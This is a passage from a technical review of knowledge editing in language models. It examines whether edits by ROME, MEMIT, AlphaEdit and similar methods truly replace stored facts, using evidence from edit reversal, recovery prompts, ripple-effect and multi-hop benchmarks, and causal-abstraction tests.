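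The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the pieces, from largest to smallest. Since a ROME edit adds a large rank-one matrix, they expected it to show up in the first few pieces, so they removed these. They tested 310 CounterFact edits in each of four models, removing up to 15 pieces. A reversal counted as successful if the model's next word matched the unedited model's. All results below are percentages.

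| Model | Original next word after removing one piece | Best result | New object remaining at the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98, where 1 means identical directions). Removing it therefore comes close to subtracting the edit, so it isn't surprising that the old predictions return. This confirms that most of the old matrix remains in the edited one, but it doesn't show that the edited model was still retrieving the old fact. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces.

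Even when the old answer returns, it may come from layers other than the edited one. In the earlier two-by-two example of outweighing other layers, the edited matrix gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "Seattle" a score of 0. Removing the matrix's largest piece changes these scores to about 0.02 and 0.22. The other layers still add 0.9 for "Seattle", bringing its total to 1.12, so it becomes the answer again. The edited layer contributes only 0.22 of that total, down from 0.8 before the edit.

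Youssef and colleagues' results with AlphaEdit suggest that something similar may happen in real models. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that preserved facts hardly use, so its edits don't stand out among the largest pieces. The best results, 81% in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3 8B, required removing 475 and 2,162 pieces, respectively, from each edited matrix. A matrix in Llama 3 8B has at most 4,096 pieces, so this removed more than half of them, including all the largest, in every edited layer. The model could still often produce its original next word, which suggests that the strongest parts of those matrices weren't essential for doing so.

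The qualification about next words also applies here. One AlphaEdit prompt was about where the writer Concha Espina had died, and the edit inserted "Melbourne". Unedited GPT-2 XL had continued the prompt with "the age of 84", and after the reversal the continuation was "the age of 87". This counts as a successful reversal because the next word, "the", is the same, although neither continuation names a place.

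Removing the new answer was also easier than restoring the old behaviour. At the best setting in GPT-J, the new object remained in only 2.3% of cases, but the original next word returned in 80%. In the remaining cases, almost 18%, the model wrote something else. The discarded pieces may have included part of what the model needed for its original prediction. They may also have mattered so much to the layer in general that removing them changed the wording.

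The method also worked on edits made with MEND, which doesn't depend on causal tracing. Removing one piece from each edited matrix eliminated almost all MEND edits and restored the original next word in more than 70% of cases. Edits can therefore be reversed even when the editing method doesn't first locate the fact. The same is likely true of any method that adds a small number of strong directions to an otherwise intact matrix.

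Youssef and colleagues could also identify the new object from the edited weights alone. They trained one layer of the model to output the new object when given an edited matrix, without the prompt or the subject. This worked in 91% to 99% of cases for ROME, depending on the model, but in less than 3% for AlphaEdit. They attribute the difference to ROME's tendency to make the new object excessively probable. AlphaEdit's edits still succeed, so an edit doesn't need to leave such a conspicuous trace in the weights. Holmov and colleagues studied only ROME and MEMIT, and their account of how a very strong signal determines the output may not apply to AlphaEdit in the same form.

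### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Adding text to the prompt, like changing the weights, can make an edited model return to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but reverts when certain text comes before it. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States names Joe Biden again if the prompt begins with a question about whether Joe Biden is the president.

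The tests used three kinds of added text: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary of the old object, and repetitions of the old object's name. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the old answer. All three editing methods had succeeded on every prompt without added text.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
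| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The researchers built the test set from cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so the high rates are expected and don't measure how common superficial edits are. The added text also names the old object every time, so the model might be copying Joe Biden's name from the start of the prompt rather than recalling that he was president. Adding text about a third person would help to separate these possibilities. If the model named that person just as often, its reversion to the old answer would be little evidence of what it remembers.

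Xie and colleagues then investigated how the old answer reaches the output by finding attention heads in later layers whose outputs favoured it and setting those outputs to zero. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads therefore help to bring the old answer back, but even without them it remained more probable than the new one.

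At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers. The added text weakened the new answer there but did little to strengthen the old one. This pattern would appear if later heads copied the old object directly from the added text. It could also appear if heads store a link between the subject and the old object in their own weights, a possibility raised by Geva and colleagues.

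The researchers split these heads' output matrices into rank-one pieces. In one head in the last layer, they combined the 10% of pieces that contributed most to the old answer and translated the result into words. The old answer was among the top five words in 73% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the new answer. This shows that the head carries the old answer when the model reverts, but the head may not store the fact, because the input determines how strongly each piece contributes, and the input includes a prompt that names the old object.

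In Xie and colleagues' experiments, later attention carries the old answer, while Holmov and colleagues associate it with the new one. The findings are compatible if attention passes on whichever information is strong in the context. They also suggest that attention by itself doesn't favour either the edited or the original fact.

### Recovery without naming the answer

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoided the problem of copying. They left the edited weights unchanged and trained a prefix of 16 vectors, rather than ordinary words, on 1,000 edited facts, then tested it on 1,000 others. Because the same prefix came before every prompt, it couldn't contain the old answer to each new question.

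The study covered five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of the new facts, with a range of 72% to 86% across combinations of model and method. A prefix made of ordinary text restored it for 49.0%, so a user with access only to the model's text interface can sometimes bring back the old behaviour. For a developer trying to remove private information, this is a more serious weakness than recovery that requires access to the weights.

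The 80.07% figure measures agreement with the unedited model, not correctness. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct fact for only 21.7% of prompts, so most of the predictions the prefix restored there can't have been part of a correct answer. Llama 3 provides better evidence about facts, because the unedited model answered 52.8% of prompts correctly and the prefix restored its top prediction in about 83% of cases. Unless the two measurements used very different facts, many of the restored predictions must have been part of correct answers.

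The prefixes also helped unedited models, raising the average share of correct answers, as judged by another language model, from 35.8% to 55.1%. The prefixes must do more than counteract edits. They may make a model more likely to complete the prompt with the requested fact rather than some other plausible phrase, and this general effect could explain part of the recovery in edited models. The gain also shows that a model can fail to state a fact in response to an ordinary prompt and still be able to produce it, so failure on such a prompt is weak evidence that an edit has removed anything.

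Baser and colleagues found that in models edited with MEMIT, the prefix weakened the update's signal by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The prefix comes before the subject, so it can change the key that the subject produces. If the new key matches the edited one less closely, the update has less effect. But the reduction was similar for facts that returned and facts that didn't, so it can't explain the recovery by itself.

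Baser and colleagues also compared the internal states of the edited and unedited models at the end of the prompt. Without the prefix, the cosine similarity in the last layer was between 0.66 and 0.80. When both models received the same prefix, it rose to at least 0.987. The prefix seems largely to bypass the edit, so that the two models compute almost the same thing. They state that their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism, and that recovering the old behaviour doesn't prove that the fact is intact in any particular internal representation.

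If the prefix bypasses the edit, the model would still recall the original fact in any context that moves the subject's key far enough from the key used in the edit. Testing with paraphrases that begin with the subject can't detect this, because they leave the key unchanged.

Baser and colleagues also tested the masks independently, training them with Holmov and colleagues' method and applying them to all five editing methods. The masks restored the unedited model's top prediction in 62% to 83% of cases, so their success extends beyond ROME and MEMIT. But when applied to unedited GPT-2 XL, they reduced the share of correct answers from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. In Llama 3, they lowered it by at most 3.9 percentage points. In GPT-2 XL, therefore, the masks suppress the edit but also remove weights that help with ordinary recall, or at least disturb it.

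### What the surviving fact implies about storage

Most of these edits probably don't replace the original fact throughout the model. A simple pruning rule or a shared prefix can bring back the original object, and neither contains the answers to the facts it was tested on, so some link between the subject and that object must have survived the edit. The exact share of facts that survive is uncertain because the studies mostly count how often an old prediction returns, and many of those predictions weren't facts.

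An edit can fail to replace the original fact even if the edited layer stored that fact. A ROME edit leaves almost all of the old matrix in place, so the original link could still be in that layer. It could also be in other layers, as Meng and colleagues' hypothesis allows. The experiments with masks, rank-one pieces and prefixes can't distinguish these cases, because each weakens the new signal without showing which weights then supply the old answer.

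The original link's survival further weakens the inference that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds, since an edit can succeed without reaching the main place where the link was. Holmov and colleagues suggest that methods such as ROME and MEMIT may be inherently limited to suppressing facts. Their results support the view that the edits they tested suppressed facts, but a method that changed every layer contributing to a fact might still replace it.

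The evidence is less favorable to the claim that the edited site is the whole mechanism of recall. AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 8B could be reversed after more than half of the rank-one pieces in each edited matrix were removed, and crudely pruning a large part of one layer restored the preference for the original object. Other components can apparently carry out much of the recall when the site is badly damaged. They may contribute less in an undamaged model, because later layers can compensate for missing ones through self-repair. The experiments therefore show that the model has another way to reach the answer, but not how much the unedited model relies on it.

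## Does an edited model use the new fact as it uses facts learned in training?

Even if an edit leaves the original fact somewhere in the model, the new fact could still work like any other. A model uses a fact learned in training in many contexts, and may use the Space Needle's location to name the tower's country, list a city's sights or suggest a route. If ROME changed the store that all these computations use, "Paris" should influence the output wherever "Seattle" did before. If it only changed a place that can control the output, "Paris" should appear on prompts similar to the one used for the edit but often be missing elsewhere.

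Unedited models don't use all the facts they learned in training as flexibly as tests of editing require, so a model can fail a test on an edited fact for reasons unrelated to the edit. A failure is evidence against the edit only if the model would have passed the same test on a fact learned in training.

### One edit, four prompts

Suppose an edit has placed the Space Needle in Paris.

| Test | Prompt | Answer that fits the edit |
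|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "To see the Space Needle, travel to the city of" | Paris |
| Reversed question | "The tower in Paris with a saucer-shaped top is the" | Space Needle |
| Two-step question | "The country where the Space Needle stands is" | France |
| Unrelated prompt | "The Colosseum stands in the city of" | Rome |

The paraphrase is the easiest for ROME, because it contains the tower's name, which activates the edit.

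The reversed prompt doesn't contain the name, so the edit has little effect. The post *But is it really in Rome* drew attention to this problem in 2022. According to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the post found that edits often failed to carry over to the reverse direction or to synonyms, which suggests that edits attach to words rather than concepts.

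Ordinary training also often teaches a fact in only one direction, a failure known as the reversal curse. An unedited model that can name the Space Needle when asked about Seattle probably learned to do so from text that mentions the city first. Editing the tower's location to Paris doesn't change that association, so the model may say the Space Needle is in Paris and still list it among Seattle's sights. These answers are inconsistent, but a model that learned the new location from a single sentence in training might give them too.

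In the two-step question, the edited module adds its vector at "Needle". But ROME tuned that vector to make the model output "Paris", and the tuning didn't reward a vector that later layers could use to look up the country. On the unrelated prompt, the edit should have no effect if the Colosseum's key doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's.

### Ripple effects

If an edited fact were true, some related facts would have to change and others would have to stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the required changes ripple effects. Their benchmark contains 4,000 edits according to the paper's breakdown, although the abstract gives 5,000. Half of the 4,000 insert facts newly added to Wikidata, and the rest insert false facts about random or popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test queries on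 average.

The researchers kept an edit only if it succeeded on its own prompt, and a query only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. The table gives GPT-2 XL's average accuracy in percent. The examples come from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| What the query tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
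| A further fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| A description that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Another fact about the subject | Prince's mother, who should stay the same | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row shows the clearest failure. The edit doesn't change the correct answers to these queries, and the model had answered them correctly before, so an edit without side effects would score 100%. The model doesn't have to infer anything, but after a ROME edit it got more than 60% of them wrong. CounterFact's neighborhood score can't detect this damage because it covers only other subjects.

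Models did much better on aliases of the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. This counts against edits attaching only to particular words, although this alias shares a word with the original name. The high alias scores also raise the overall averages, which ranged from 38% to 66% across the models.

In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on the logical consequences of edits to random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a popular subject requires more other facts to change.

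They also examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In 31% to 45% they gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest they named something else or wrote unrelated text. In these failures, the edit therefore usually changed the answers to related questions without making them consistent with the new fact.

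The researchers compared these edits with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, and by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX. These gaps are approximate because the filtering left a different set of questions for each method. The models could evidently draw many of the required conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt, so a general inability to reason can't explain all of ROME's failures.

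### Questions that chain several facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Their main test used 3,000 such questions, with one to four facts in each chain edited to be false. They counted a model as correct on a question if it correctly answered any of three wordings.

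The chained questions use only facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time, but the unedited model answered just 40.5% of the questions. The table shows the results after the edits, in percent.

| GPT-J | Every fact in the chain recalled separately | Chained question answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
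| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall all the necessary facts for 84.6% of the questions. If it then chained those facts as well as the unedited model did, it would answer roughly 0.846 × 40.5%, or 34%, of the questions correctly. It answered 7.4% correctly. Unsuccessful edits and GPT-J's ordinary weakness at chaining facts don't explain the remaining gap of about 27 points.

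The gap was even larger on a second set of 1,868 questions about real-world changes. ROME inserted the facts almost perfectly, but the share of chained questions that GPT-J answered correctly fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. With MEND, whose edits don't rely on causal tracing, the share was 16.0%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the share rose to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. Some weight edits can therefore support reasoning fairly well, but Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND suits certain relations in this set, such as heads of state, so the result may not extend to other facts.

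The unedited scores may still be too high a baseline. The training text could have stated directly that Carrie Johnson was the wife of the prime minister, so the unedited model would not have had to combine two facts. Lindsey and colleagues found such a shortcut alongside the two-step path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training can't have supplied a direct answer for a chain that contains a newly invented fact. Some of the 27 points may therefore reflect the loss of shortcuts rather than a defect in the edited fact.

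### Where in the chain the edited fact comes

A transformer runs its layers in order, so information that first appears in layer 15 can't reach layer 5 at any token in the same pass. This limits which questions an edit to an early layer can affect.

To complete "The country where the Space Needle stands is", the model needs the edited fact first. An early layer can supply "Paris", and later layers can then find France. To complete "The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in the city of", the model has to identify the tower before it can look up the location, and by then it may already have passed the edited layer. This is the problem that He and colleagues call "hopping too late", after work by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and complete the rest of the reasoning in later ones.

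He and colleagues tested the explanation by editing facts with ROME at different depths in GPT-J. They used 240 two-step questions that needed the edited fact in the first step and 359 that needed it in the second. They also checked whether the model gave the new fact when asked for it directly in new words, and reported the results as percentages.

| Edited layer | Needed first: direct question | Needed first: two-step question | Needed second: direct question | Needed second: two-step question |
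|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Later edits worked better when the model needed the edited fact for the second step of a question, and earlier edits worked better when it needed the fact for the first. This pattern is stronger than it appears in the raw scores, because later edits also did worse on direct questions. As a share of the direct score, the two-step score rose from about 5% at layer 5 to about 36% at layer 20 when the edited fact came second, and fell from 31% to 10% when it came first.

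Edits at later layers did worse on direct questions because the subject's key depends more on the prompt's wording there. Over 500 facts, the average cosine similarity between the subject's key in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. ROME adds less of its new vector when the key matches less closely.

Depth doesn't explain every failure. An edit can also make the model stop at the intermediate answer and say "Paris" when the question asks for a country. He and colleagues measured this by removing the intermediate answer from the model's output and counting the correct answers again. After edits at layer 5, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, close to the unedited model's 125 under the same procedure. After edits at layer 20, it rose only from 28 to 30. These counts don't match the percentages in the table, so they are useful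 mainly for comparison with one another. They show that after an early edit the model often has the final answer available but ranks the intermediate answer above it, while after a late edit it seldom reaches the final answer.

He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20. The average score on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% with an edit at layer 5 alone. All of the gain came from questions where the model needed the edited fact second, on which the score rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. When the model needed the fact first, the score fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. But the edited object is the right answer to every question that needs the edited fact second, so a model that produced this object too readily would also score well. This appears to have happened, because on 100 CounterFact edits the neighborhood score fell from 76.3 to 17.0 and the generated text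 became much more repetitive. Not all of the improvement can therefore count as better use of the fact.

*ACE* explains the same failure in more detail. It distinguishes "query" neurons, which respond to the intermediate entity, from "value" neurons in later layers, which help produce the final answer. In GPT-J, switching off the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 lowered performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and switching off those in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. These results support the idea that some neurons detect the intermediate entity and others then retrieve the next fact.

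*ACE* edits both groups of layers. IFMET, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, had already used multi-step prompts to edit both shallow and deep MLP layers. The averages below, in percent, were measured after editing, on chained questions that the unedited models almost always answered correctly.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98.4 | 35.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
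| Qwen3 8B | 99.2 | 28.8 | 18.7 | 58.2 |

ACE did better than MEMIT when an edit changed two or more facts in the chain, but when only one changed, MEMIT scored 64.3% in GPT-J and ACE scored 45.3%. ROME also inserted single facts in GPT-J only 64.2% of the time in this study, compared with 88.3% in Zhong and colleagues' tests, so the older methods may be able to do better than they did here.

Skipping the two most important value layers lowered ACE's average in Qwen3 8B from 58.2% to 34.7%. Success on the edited facts themselves also fell, from 99.4% to 71.9%, so part of the drop is unrelated to chaining. Some of the reported layer positions are also doubtful. *ACE* puts GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. The general claim that value layers matter for multi-step recall is better supported than their reported positions.

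The depth limit also explains why written reasoning helps. Once the model writes "Space Needle" as an intermediate answer, the name enters the next pass at the lowest layer and can activate an edit in an early layer. With written reasoning, ROME's score in Zhong and colleagues' main test rose from 7.4% to 19.9%, while the unedited model's score hardly changed.

These results are evidence about where the original fact was stored. If an unedited model answers a question by chaining two steps, and the second step needs the tower's location, the location must be available to the model's later layers. An edit to layer 5 changes only one of the places where the model can get it. The storage claim could still be true of layer 5, but that layer couldn't be the only store the model uses.

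### When the edited name appears in an unrelated prompt

An edit is unlikely to cause errors on the usual specificity test. A prompt about the Colosseum doesn't mention the Space Needle, so the edited module probably won't add its vector. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the test harder by putting the edited statement before the prompt. In the example used here, the model would read "The Space Needle is in Paris. The Colosseum stands in the city of", and the correct answer would still be "Rome".

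The edited module adds its vector at "Needle", and attention at the end of the prompt can copy that vector into an answer about the Colosseum. In one of the benchmark's prompts, the model must give Montesquieu's native language after an edit has changed another person's native language to English. Cohen and colleagues report that existing editing methods had unwanted side effects and low specificity on the benchmark.

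This test is closer to ordinary use, since a text about one landmark often mentions another. But the new object also appears in the prompt, so even an unedited model might repeat it. Only errors beyond those an unedited model makes on the same two sentences count against the edit. A comparison with a fact learned in training would also be useful. An unedited model should rarely answer "Seattle" when "The Space Needle is in Seattle" comes before the question about the Colosseum.

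### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, 2025) suspect that edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new object that bypasses the rest of the sentence. They edited 2,000 facts with each of nine methods, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made each edit in a positive or negative form and tested it in both forms. In one example, the positive form is that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the negative form is that it is not English.

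The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama 3 produced the edited object after MEMIT edits. In the two columns where the prompt conflicts with the edit, a model that understood the prompt should rarely produce that object.

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
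| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 wrongly gave the edited object after "is not" in only 4.2% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the method, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. But the failures on the other datasets are large.

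The design of these edits makes such failures likely. The word "not" comes after the name, so it can't affect the edited module's output at "Darrieux". When the edit itself uses "is not English", the search looks for a vector that makes "English" the next word. A vector that promotes "English" strongly enough does this, but it also promotes "English" after "is".

Part of the same difficulty arises with facts learned in training. In an unedited model too, the computation at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so later components must handle the negation. An unedited model might well continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". Liu and colleagues' main tables contain no scores for unedited models, so we can't tell from the high numbers how much of the problem the edits cause.

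Their second test presents the edited fact as a statement and asks whether it is true or false. The answer doesn't contain the new object, so a vector that only makes the word "English" more likely helps little. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT produced the new object in 93.4% of cases but judged the statement correctly in only 37.3%. On zsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%.

Every statement in this test is true given the edit, so a model that tends to answer "false" will score badly whatever it has learned. There is some evidence that a model can be biased toward one answer. After edits with the EMMET method, Qwen2.5 produced the new object for 38.2% of the MQuAKE facts but accepted 74.1% of the statements. Correcting for this would require knowing how often an unedited model accepts statements of facts it learned in training.

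### Multiple-choice questions

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, included an unedited model. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three methods. They then asked multiple-choice questions that offered the model's original answer and the new one, and one version added an "uncertain" option. They call it "surface compliance" when an edited model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from the options.

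| Llama 3 8B | Wrote the new answer (%) | Chose the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit clearly produced surface compliance, since they barely changed what the model chose. AlphaEdit, the only locate-then-edit method in the comparison, largely passed, so the result gives little support to a general claim that locate-then-edit methods change only the wording of an answer. AlphaEdit again lowered the model's scores on broad tests of ability.

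This is hard to reconcile with the true-or-false results, where Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit wrote 82.4% of the new zsRE answers but accepted only 47.3% of the statements. The studies used different models and different numbers of edits. Multiple-choice options also name the new object, which may make the choice easier for a model whose edit promotes that name.

Gu and colleagues also added a passage to the prompt that supported the original answer. The share of questions on which the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. A passage supporting the new answer had nearly the same effect on the unedited model, which then chose the new answer 88.5% of the time and so kept its original answer at most 11.5% of the time. Since a contradicting passage also overrides facts learned in training, its effect on the edited model isn't a sign that the edit is superficial.

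A difference did appear when the researchers edited the same facts repeatedly. After a first round of edits, they inserted a different set of answers and then tried to restore the first set. With AlphaEdit, this third round didn't fully undo the effects of the second. The model chose the restored answers in 56.8% of cases, compared with 79.4% after the first round.

### Finding a fair comparison

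The studies differ in how fully they account for failures that also occur without editing. Zhong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues report scores for unedited models. Cohen and colleagues and *ACE* select questions that the unedited model can answer, which partly controls for these failures. He and colleagues report results for the unedited model in their analysis of intermediate answers but not in their main comparison of layers.

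None of these comparisons holds the fact constant. The unedited model learned "Seattle" from many documents, some of which probably also say that the Space Needle is in the United States, in Washington or near Puget Sound, so it can answer questions about these without inferring anything from the city. An edit supplies only one sentence, so the edited model has to infer the rest. A closer comparison would use ordinary training to teach one copy of a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, edit the same fact into another copy, and test both on the same questions.

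The training documents would need to give the tower's location only as Paris, so that the two copies had the same information and any remaining difference came from how they had acquired it. If the documents also placed the tower in France, a correct answer about the country would show only that the model had learned a second fact.

On the present evidence, models use facts inserted by ROME and MEMIT less well than facts learned in training, and the models' ordinary weaknesses don't fully explain the gap. The best evidence is that edited models lose other facts about the edited subject, and that they do worse on questions that chain the new fact with others, even after accounting for failed edits and the unedited models' failure rate on those questions. Results on reversed questions add little to this case, and results on negation can't add much without a comparison to unedited models. The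 gap doesn't show that the edited layer never held the original fact, because an editing method can write a new fact badly into a layer that does store facts.

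## What tests would separate the mechanism of recall from a place where the output can be changed?

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may use the new fact badly, and may answer "Seattle" again when other text precedes the question. At least three accounts of recall are compatible with this behaviour.

- The single-store account is that the middle-layer MLP module at "Needle" holds the link between the tower and Seattle, and the edit replaces that link.
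- The distributed account is that many components each hold part of the link, and the edit outweighs them from one place.
- The relay account is that the module only passes on which landmark the prompt names. Later layers look up the city, and the edit injects a ready-made answer.

The accounts predict different results for five tests.

| Test | Single store | Distributed | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
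| Remove the site | The model loses "Seattle" | The model usually still answers "Seattle" | The model loses "Seattle", unless the tower's identity can take another route |
| Make equally optimized edits at matched random sites | Edits work clearly better at the original site | Edits work about equally well at many sites | Edits work wherever a new signal can reach the output |
| Swap the site's output with another landmark's | The answer becomes the other landmark's city | The answer changes only after swaps at many sites | The answer becomes the other landmark's city |
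| Compare the later path of edited and natural facts | The same later components treat both alike | Later layers receive "Paris" from the edit and "Seattle" from other sites | Natural facts need a later lookup that the edit bypasses |
| Look for "Seattle" after the edit | It is gone | It survives at other sites | It survives in later layers |

It takes clear results from two tests to identify which of the three accounts is right. The swap distinguishes the distributed account from the other two, and the search for the old fact does the same for the single-store account. For example, if the swap changed the answer and "Seattle" survived the edit, the relay account would fit best.

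Actual results are harder to interpret. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the original facts remain encoded after ROME and MEMIT edits, but the original answer, "Seattle", could survive even if the edited module were its only store, because ROME leaves most of the matrix intact. Both accounts could also be partly true of the same model, with one module storing part of the link and relaying the rest.

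The random-site test depends on how closely the random sites match the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch found that optimized edits to random attention heads could work as well as edits to carefully chosen ones, but they studied truthfulness rather than factual recall. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used a better control in Qwen3-1.7B. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the model's answers, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers, so the random sets must have recovered about 32%. The paper warns that when a signal is weak, a control that doesn't match the components' general importance can by itself make the effect look localized. For example, a component that helps with almost every prompt will seem important for recalling facts about the Space Needle if researchers compare it with components that do very little.

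### Swapping the Space Needle and the Colosseum

Researchers run the model on two prompts, "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They then repeat the first prompt, but replace the module's output at "Needle" with its output at the last token of "Colosseum". Suppose "Seattle" normally receives 4 points of support and "Rome" receives none (all scores are invented).

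| Account | Support for "Seattle" after the swap | Support for "Rome" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single store supplying 3.6 of the 4 points | 0.4 | 3.6 | Rome |
| Ten equal sites, one swapped | 3.6 | 0.4 | Seattle |
| Ten equal sites, six swapped | 1.6 | 2.4 | Rome |
| Relay | 0 | 4 | Rome |

Under the relay account, the swap passes the Colosseum's identity to later layers, which then retrieve "Rome". The single-store account also predicts "Rome", but for a different reason. Swapping the whole residual stream would be even less informative, because it would probably produce "Rome" under all three accounts.

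Swapping weights between models could distinguish the single-store account from the relay account. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model from the same starting point, on documents that differ only in whether they place the tower in Seattle or Paris, and then move the module's weights from the Paris copy into the Seattle copy. The answer should change to "Paris" if the module is the only store, and stay "Seattle" if the module only identifies the tower. Unlike in a ROME edit, training determines where the new fact is written. The researchers would also have to check that the transplant leaves other facts intact, since a module may work badly outside the network it trained with.

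### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Swapping an internal state between two runs is an interchange intervention. Researchers use it to test whether a network computes its answer in the same steps as a simpler algorithm. A causal abstraction is a simpler description of the network whose variables respond to interventions in the same way as the parts of the network that they represent. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe how researchers score the match. They pair a variable $V$ in the algorithm $A$ with a part $H$ of the network $M$. They then set both to the values they take on a source input $s$ while running a base input $b$, and compare the outputs. If agreement means giving the same answer, the score over $N$ pairs is

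$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\,M(b;\, H \leftarrow H(s)) = A(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\,\big]$$

This is the interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 1 means that the algorithm predicted the network's answer after every swap.

For example, an algorithm might first find a landmark's city and then the city's country. Let $V$ be the city, and suppose the base prompt is about the Space Needle's country and the source prompt is about the Colosseum's. Setting $V$ to "Rome" makes the algorithm answer "Italy", so the network should also answer "Italy" after the matching swap.

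The network would give the same answer if $H$ held the landmark's identity instead of its city. A question about the year the tower opened can distinguish these possibilities. Swapping only the city should leave the answer at 1962, while swapping the identity should change it to the Colosseum's year. The 2022 hypothesis is that the module outputs many properties at once, so swapping its whole output would change the answers about both the city and the year. To isolate the city, researchers have to find a direction within that output, and they can search for one by gradient descent using Distributed Alignment Search. Makelov and Wu disagreed about this kind of search, so a direction found on some landmarks should also work on landmarks that weren't used to find it.

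Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a natural fact when they replaced Texas with California. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls for interventions on attention heads too. Researchers need matched interventions before they assign a head a role, even if removing the head harms the model, restoring it repairs the harm, and a probe can read the relevant information from it.

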